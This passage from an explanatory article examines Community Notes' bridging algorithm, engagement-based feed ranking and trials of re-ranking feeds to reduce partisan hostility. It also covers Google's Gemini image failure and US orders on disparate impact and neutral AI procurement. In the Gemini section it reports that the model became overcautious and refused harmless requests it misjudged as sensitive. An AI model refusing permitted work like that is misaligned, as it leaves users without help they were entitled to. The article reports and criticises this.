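| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 2 of 20 = 10% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 74% | 68% |
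| Note factor | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.45 |

For note 1, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the right, which matches the ratings. Note 1 would win a majority vote, but the algorithm ranks note 2 higher and, with a threshold of 0.4, would publish only that one. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero when there is little evidence, so a few favourable ratings can't get a note published. X publishes the code and data, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the algorithm's decisions. Defendants scored by COMPAS had no comparable way to check its formula.

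This rule does not try to equalise the effect on each party. As a proxy for whether a post is false, it uses whether people who usually disagree find a correction helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, reports that early research suggests published notes tend to be accurate, at least on some topics. But opponents can also agree on something false. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that rival majority groups may share a prejudice against a minority, and that the algorithm could then reward notes that express it.

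The formula also assumes that one scale can describe the disagreement. The Board gives the example of a country clearly divided over politics whose note-writers disagree more about a football star. The algorithm would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) also points out that no note can appear until people from both sides have rated it, and that a small language community may never have enough raters on each side.

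### Partisan balance, speed and reach

If biased fact-checkers caused the gap between the parties, it should disappear when opponents have to agree. Renault and colleagues tested this on 218,382 English-language notes that X users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those notes that reached the public | 10.4% | 6.8% |
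| Notes that reached the public | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many public notes as Democrats' posts, because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to win agreement. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with public notes.

Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats still outnumbered Republicans, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the company. Democratic note-writers seem unlikely to have produced the gap by targeting opponents, because the agreement rule should have filtered out purely partisan notes and narrowed the gap. However, the success rate depends on the notes as well as the posts. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 reached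 the public. If Republicans wrote many weak notes about Democrats, some false posts by Democrats may have gone without a public note because nobody wrote a good one.

*Community Notes* observes that bridging does not address bias by omission, because members choose which posts to write notes about. Research reviewed in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) suggests that they tend to choose posts by political opponents. The paper also reports that some researchers think X is too polarised for the algorithm to deal with the most divisive posts.

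Waiting for agreement delays notes. The Oversight Board cites one study that found an average delay of 65.7 hours between a post and its note, and another that found an average of 26 hours, by which time most misleading posts had passed their peak. Only 8.3% of the notes that X users proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 reached the public. A further study found that when someone had proposed an accurate note on a misleading post, users never saw the note in 74% of cases. During the 2024 riots in England that followed the Southport stabbings, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

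*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that even a published note may disappear, because the algorithm keeps updating its estimates as new ratings arrive. The Board cites research suggesting that hostile raters could deliberately remove accurate notes if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes being published had been broadly falling since May 2024, which may discourage people from writing more.

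Some of this results from a demanding standard, which also keeps out partisan and poorly sourced notes. Several studies found that people shared a misleading post less once it carried a note, sometimes much less. The evidence supports using notes as a correction that both sides may accept, but notes are a weak defence against a rumour that spreads within hours.

### Meta's policy since January 2025

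On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes there, based on X's published algorithm. Under the old programme, professional organisations rated posts, and Meta could show the ones they rated false to fewer people. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, a note doesn't affect how widely people can share a post or penalise the post's author. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections.

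A wrongly added note therefore does less harm than a wrong rating did under the old programme. If the threshold for acting depends on the harm from each kind of error, Meta could justify acting on weaker evidence than before. In practice, the agreement rule requires stronger evidence, and in September 2025 Meta reported that only about 6% of proposed notes were published.

Meta has since released larger numbers. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, quotes its figures of 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes and over 200 million people in the United States who saw a note in July 2026. That is about one published note for every 28 contributors. Mündges argues that such totals are little help in judging whether the notes work.

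They also don't show which falsehoods go uncorrected. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the fact-checking programme did, and that its notes are newer than X's and need time. Meta can be labelling more posts overall while missing most of those AFP checked, because volunteers may correct many posts that professionals would never have chosen.

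The US midterm elections in November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since the change. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before and found that about a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others added opinions or unnecessary context.

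Outside the United States, Meta still pays fact-checkers. On 9 September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, and it plans to phase out fact-checking there once it is confident that they work well. In March the Oversight Board took no position on whether Meta should keep fact-checking, because Meta hadn't asked. After the Latin American announcement, the Board urged Meta to keep fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board had also advised Meta to leave repressive countries out of the initial expansion until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. The test includes Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled many of its critics.

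Meta told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including the ratings for each note. By November 2026 it offered only a web page with about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and it declined to tell Mantzarlis when it would publish more. Without the rejected notes and the ratings, outsiders can't compare the parties on Meta's platforms as Renault and colleagues did on X.

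## Ranking social media posts for what users value

Fact-checks and notes reach only a small share of posts, while ranking affects which posts people see. Users of X write about 400 million posts a day and each reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company would like to keep every user entertained, but nobody can measure in advance how entertaining a post will be to a given person. Platforms therefore use a measurable proxy, engagement (clicking, liking, replying, sharing or watching).

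### From predictions to an order

When someone opens a feed, the platform gathers candidate posts and estimates how likely this person is to take each kind of action on each post. It multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (share weight × chance of a share).

The post with the highest score appears first. As a made-up example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a share has a weight of 2, and the company is considering two weights for a reply.

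| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| News about a local bus route | 20% | 3% | 3% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 8% | 6% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Raising the reply weight from 1 to 10 reverses the order, although the predictions stay the same. The photo loses first place once the weight passes 4, and the insult leads above about 4.7. The company could not work out which weight to use by improving its predictions.

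Real formulas have more terms. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its weights. Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, said the aim was to make the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research finding that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site.

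Facebook had a second reason, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) obtained for The Wall Street Journal. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people would eventually leave. It called its new objective "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and measured it in points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

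The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the site, comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

Staff traced much of the trouble to the points for comments and reshares, which scored quarrels as highly as conversations. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while the publisher's videos and articles on self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, those comments would have been worth 480,000 likes.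 A Polish political party estimated that the new formula had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India, and wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The weight Facebook gave to emoji reactions has probably attracted more criticism than it deserves. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that from 2017 an angry reaction counted five times as much as a like. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the same weight applied to "love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often, and that Facebook later cut the weight for anger to zero. Anger can therefore have supplied only a small share of all reaction points, though it may have supplied a much larger share on political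 posts.

Much of the evidence against the 2018 formula comes from people with a stake in blaming it. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in six months, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for the party's own tone. Facebook's tests on reshares are better evidence. One part of the formula promoted posts that were likely to gather comments and shares as users reshared them. When Facebook weakened this part for posts about politics and health, less false content spread, and the company adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020.

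Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was protecting the score even though the complaint was that it no longer represented the goal. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

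The company denied that the change had caused political division. A spokesperson told FOX Business that the change was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations between family and friends, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address the staff's finding that the formula rewarded people for inflaming them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

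### Goodhart's law

Backstrom was describing Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 posts on a network draw many comments. Of these, 80 start friendly conversations and 20 start quarrels, so a high comment count is a fairly good sign of a friendly conversation. The platform then begins to promote posts with many comments. Publishers notice and write more posts that start quarrels, raising the number from 20 to 120, while friends post as before. Now only 80 of the 200 most discussed posts, or 40%, are friendly. The algorithm may still predict comments just as accurately, so the company would not see the problem in its accuracy figures.

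Ranking posts by comments can promote outrage even if publishers don't change their behaviour. An algorithm that searches millions of posts for those with the most comments will find extreme cases, which may get their comments because of outrage even if most discussed posts don't.

Patients did not exploit the US hospital's cost score, so changing the target once could correct most of the disparity. But a platform that finds a better formula for ranking posts has to keep checking it, because publishers will adapt to it too.

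### What users say they want

Facebook inferred what was meaningful from what people did. Economists call this relying on revealed preferences, and the alternative is to ask people for their stated preferences. In February 2023, Milli and her colleagues compared the two approaches with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

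The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

| | Algorithm's choice compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
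| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's experiments found that people spent longer on the platform when the algorithm ranked their feed than when the newest tweets came first. Yet the study's participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The chronological feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating 20 tweets in a row is different from scrolling past them.

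Milli and colleagues also explored a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Readers would have seen about as many attacks on their opponents as before, but fewer tweets from the opponents themselves. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore narrow what they see.

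The danger may be smaller on a real platform, which could look for civil posts by opponents among millions of candidates. The researchers also found a partial remedy. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

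In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 Americans how important values such as tradition, caring and personal freedom were to them, rather than asking about individual posts. An AI model then identified the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. The values in those posts matched the users' own to some degree, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' values and those that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

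Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply because they disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions in the data, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a reply had a weight of 27 and every other action a weight of 1, replies would make up about two-thirds of the total weight. A user who argues with opponents could therefore receive more of the posts that provoke arguments. Epstein and colleagues present this feedback loop as a hypothesis, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

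Asking people what they want doesn't guarantee a feed they like. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed users in detail and built feeds to fit their answers, but users did not prefer these to a simpler baseline. The users had approved the written descriptions of their preferences, so their answers were probably sincere. But the interviews had not established which preferences mattered most and should therefore get the most weight. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their priorities.

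### Adding a social goal to the formula

Clicks and surveys of individual posts don't measure a feed's effects on society. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed including such an effect directly in the ranking formula. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, they adapted a scale that political scientists use to measure eight antidemocratic attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Their version rates how strongly a post would encourage each attitude, from 1 to 3, for a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers used it to rate 405 political Facebook posts.

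In the first experiment, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans were randomly assigned to see one of several versions of an imitation feed, or no feed. Participants then rated their dislike of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Dislike of the other party, compared with an engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Antidemocratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 points |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced | −4.5 points |
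| Newest posts first | −4.8 points |
| No feed at all | −8.1 points |

The new ranking worked better than engagement ranking, but no better than showing the newest posts first. This is stronger evidence against engagement ranking than for its elaborate replacement. None of the feeds changed people's support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat.

Jia and colleagues then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to apply the same scale. Its total scores agreed well with the researchers' (correlation 0.75), but its ratings of support for undemocratic practices agreed no better than chance. In a further experiment with 558 people, a feed based on the model's ratings reduced hostility by about as much as one based on human ratings.

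Members of the same team tested the method on real feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) published in Science. They recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day trial during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which marked a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

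A week later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but the opposite shifts in the two experiments strengthen the evidence. Participants with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, although a trial of this size could have missed a small one.

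### A six-month trial on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Between September 2024 and February 2025 they altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users with five rankings, three of which came from a competition among researchers. One ranking raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and also lowered posts with insults or outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with ones that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group.

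Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The ranking that lowered outrage and the one that added news had the clearest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

These effects are small, and the evidence for them is moderate. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had worked and the outcomes were independent, there would have been about a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so an unusual control group could have shifted all five results. The evidence is stronger because the team registered its analysis in advance and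 the effect size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

In the trial, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X may have been able to reduce hostility without losing engagement. Users' reported experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD. Adding news reduced hostility as much as any ranking did, but it also worsened the experience the most.

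### Whose values should count

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers have no consequences for the respondent and people may claim to want worthier posts than they would read. Engagement data are also far more plentiful than survey answers. But replying angrily to an insult does not mean that a person wants to see more insults. Young American adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that platforms rank by engagement because it suits the business, not because it reflects what users value.

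A platform can rank posts using both engagement and what users say they value. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already use survey answers in ranking and that this can help keep users. The results on replies suggest an even simpler step of giving less weight to the kinds of behaviour that match people's values worst.

Reducing hostility is a separate aim, and some users may not share it. Anger at a party can be justified, and a movement against an injustice may need it. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it, but lowering the rank of posts that a classifier labels "moral outrage" could demote fair accusations along with unfair ones. A rule applied equally to both parties may also affect them unequally, as the dispute over false news showed. Piccardi and colleagues found no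 significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the trial changed their feelings, but this doesn't establish that the classifier moved the two parties' posts equally often.

Warmth towards opponents is also a proxy. People worry about hostility mainly because they think it threatens democracy, but scholars disagree about how closely the two are connected. A platform could raise the thermometer readings without making democracy safer. Jia's feeds did not change support for undemocratic practices, and the six-month trial found no effect on support for partisan violence.

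The participants in these trials agreed to take part, whereas a platform can change the feed for everyone without asking. Jia told Northeastern University that the team behind the X trial was concerned about censorship, so it removed no posts. But moving a post far enough down has much the same effect on most readers as removing it, and they are less likely to object because they don't see it happen. In the trial on X, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. In Jia's imitation feed, people saw a much greater threat to free speech when warnings covered the antidemocratic posts than when the researchers moved the same posts down.

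Engagement weights also favour some values over others, so keeping the old formula would not avoid the problem. Letting each user choose a ranking would respect individual wishes, but hostility affects people besides the user who enjoys it. A reasonable minimum would be for a platform to publish its weights and let users switch off any ranking meant to change their attitudes.

### Effects over years

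*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about short trials. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks with either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no measurable effect. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

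The researchers think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching it off. If so, a trial that removes an algorithm from people who have used it for years will understate its effect on them. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed, may have had this weakness. But the 24% of X users who had avoided the default feed may also differ from other users in how easily they change their minds.

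Stray and colleagues think their own estimates are too low. They could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, whose friends still saw and shared the usual posts. They also expect that politicians and journalists would become more constructive if a whole platform rewarded them for it. The researchers consider six months long enough to capture a lasting effect, since users adjust to a new ranking within about three months.

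Publishers may also adjust to the new formulas. They had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers, so none of these trials tested the formulas against Goodhart's law. If compassion were rewarded, publishers might become kinder, or they might phrase the same attacks in compassionate language. A platform could find out by changing the formula for a whole country, as Facebook did with reshares in Ethiopia and Myanmar, and tracking what publishers write.

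## AI models and political neutrality: Google's image generator and US federal rules

Unlike a social media company, which chooses among posts that people have already written, the developer of a generative AI model has to decide what text or pictures the model should produce when a request leaves details open. Google got this wrong in February 2024, when its chatbot Gemini produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to generate images of white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Google suspended Gemini's ability to create images of people about three weeks after launching it. In July 2025 President Donald Trump gave similar images as a reason for a new executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the government's definition of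 neutrality.

### Google's two faults

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He identified two faults: the tuning made no allowance for requests that clearly should not produce a range, and the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests because it misclassified them as sensitive. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

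Showing a range of people makes sense when the request is for "a doctor". The request doesn't mention sex or skin colour, but the picture has to show some, and a model that copies its training data may draw a white man every time. The request isn't for a particular doctor, so variety misrepresents nobody. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention skin colour either, but history largely determines what it should be. Telling the two kinds of request apart therefore requires knowledge of the world as well as the wording.

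The rule for setting thresholds by the relative harm of each error applies here too. If a false picture of history is nine times as bad as a row of identical doctors, the model should add variety only when there is more than a 90% chance that the request leaves a person's appearance open. By Raghavan's account, Google's tuning ignored the exceptions, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Such a rule can still do well on an average test. If 97 requests in 100 are open, it is right 97% of the time, but its errors are the more harmful kind, which draw press coverage.

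### Recognising when groups differ

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of fairness encourage this kind of mistake. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier tests for language models and found that 32 treated differences between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on many of them by never distinguishing between groups. The researchers use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently when there is a good reason to.

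They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. Four sets are descriptive, meaning the answers depend on facts. They cover religion in different countries, the make-up of occupations, asylum claims, and US law on when organisations may treat groups differently. For example, a shop that bans headgear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The other four are normative, meaning the answers depend on values. In one, the task is to choose which of two people should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

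The researchers score each set in two ways. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly singles out a group, out of the 1,000 where it should. Let W be the number on which it singles out a group among the 1,000 where it should not. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

Random guessing scores one third on both. Three invented models show why a developer needs both numbers:

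| | Never singles out a group | Always singles out a group | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly singles out a group (A) | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wrongly singles out a group (W) | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Difference awareness | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Contextual awareness | undefined | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on popular fairness tests, both scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Across all ten, more capable models had better contextual awareness but no greater difference awareness.

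The researchers then tested three of the larger models with four instructions of the kind developers use to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid relying on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on questions of value, but the instructions also made models get facts wrong. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them single out groups when they shouldn't.

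This is the same fault as Gemini's, in text instead of images. The models are now two years old, and the researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary use. The result about instructions is probably more durable, since a general instruction to be fair doesn't specify which cases are exceptions.

Some requests have no single correct answer. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and Google Translate has offered both translations. An image generator could similarly show several versions or ask the user what they want, instead of guessing.

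Wang and colleagues and the Trump administration both start from the Gemini images and agree that a model should not falsify facts to appear fair, but they differ on values. One of Wang and colleagues' normative sets gives a model credit for answering that more effort should be made to recruit marginalised groups into occupations where they are under-represented. Under the federal order, a developer who trained a model to give that answer by default might be encoding an ideology.

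### The order on disparate impact

Trump had already changed the government's position on fairness three months earlier, with an executive order on disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, an organisation can break discrimination law through a policy that looks neutral but has a significantly worse effect on a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The doctrine matters for algorithms because there is seldom evidence that anyone intended them to discriminate. The US hospital score did not use race and nobody designed it to disadvantage Black patients, so a discrimination claim could have rested only on its effects.

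Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Its stated reason, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), is that the doctrine "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in "racial balancing" to avoid being sued. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) adds that this violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

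That worry has some basis. Suppose an employer's software shortlists 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. The second rate is 70% of the first, below the 80% required by the four-fifths rule. The employer's cheapest way to reduce its legal risk may be to lower the score that Black applicants need, and two people with the same score would then get different decisions because of their race.

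But the order also exaggerates what the law demands. It describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, as quoted in *Trump Executive Order Takes Aim at Disparate-Impact Liability* (Gaston, 2025), but an employer can defend a practice by showing that the business needs it. A disparity can also reveal a mistake that is worth correcting for other reasons. When researchers changed what the hospital score predicted, they identified sicker patients of both races without using race or separate thresholds. A company that faces no liability for unequal effects has less reason to look for such mistakes.

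An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the 1991 law. But agencies can stop enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine and rescind their own rules. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* argues that the order misunderstands the law, and reports that the order pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements. The National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use* welcomed the order as potentially more consequential than the administration's other measures against diversity programmes.

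In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its disparate impact rule (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission ended disparate impact enforcement in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed or narrowed three protections in its lending rules that year. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to restore them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

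### Defining a neutral model

The July 2025 order, number 14319, covers large language models, which generate text in response to a user's request. It applies to models the government buys, and says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

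Because of that last exception, the second principle is partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can comply by disclosing the judgements built into a model, for instance by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request).

Agencies then had to turn the principles into contracts. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, in a memo by its director, Russell Vought (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The definition of neutrality changed as it passed from one document to the next:

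| | What a vendor must do | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Avoid favouring "dogmas such as DEI" and avoid hidden partisan judgements | Documents the vendor discloses |
| Budget office, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Documents, plus results of the vendor's bias tests if the agency wants them |
| General Services Administration draft, early 2026 | Avoid favouring DEI and all intentional partisan judgements, disclosed or not | The government's own tests, which it need not disclose |
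| Energy Department, May 2026 | Not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default | The vendor's tests, repeated yearly |
| General Services Administration final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity | The government's own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the government, so its wording matters most to vendors. GSA's early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order because it left out the exception for judgements that users can see. The agency relaxed the terms after two rounds of public comment. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions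 of the "unbiased AI principles".

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day the Pentagon issued its own contract templates. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that, under the covering memo, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but each part of the department can adapt the language.

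### Whether the definitions can be measured

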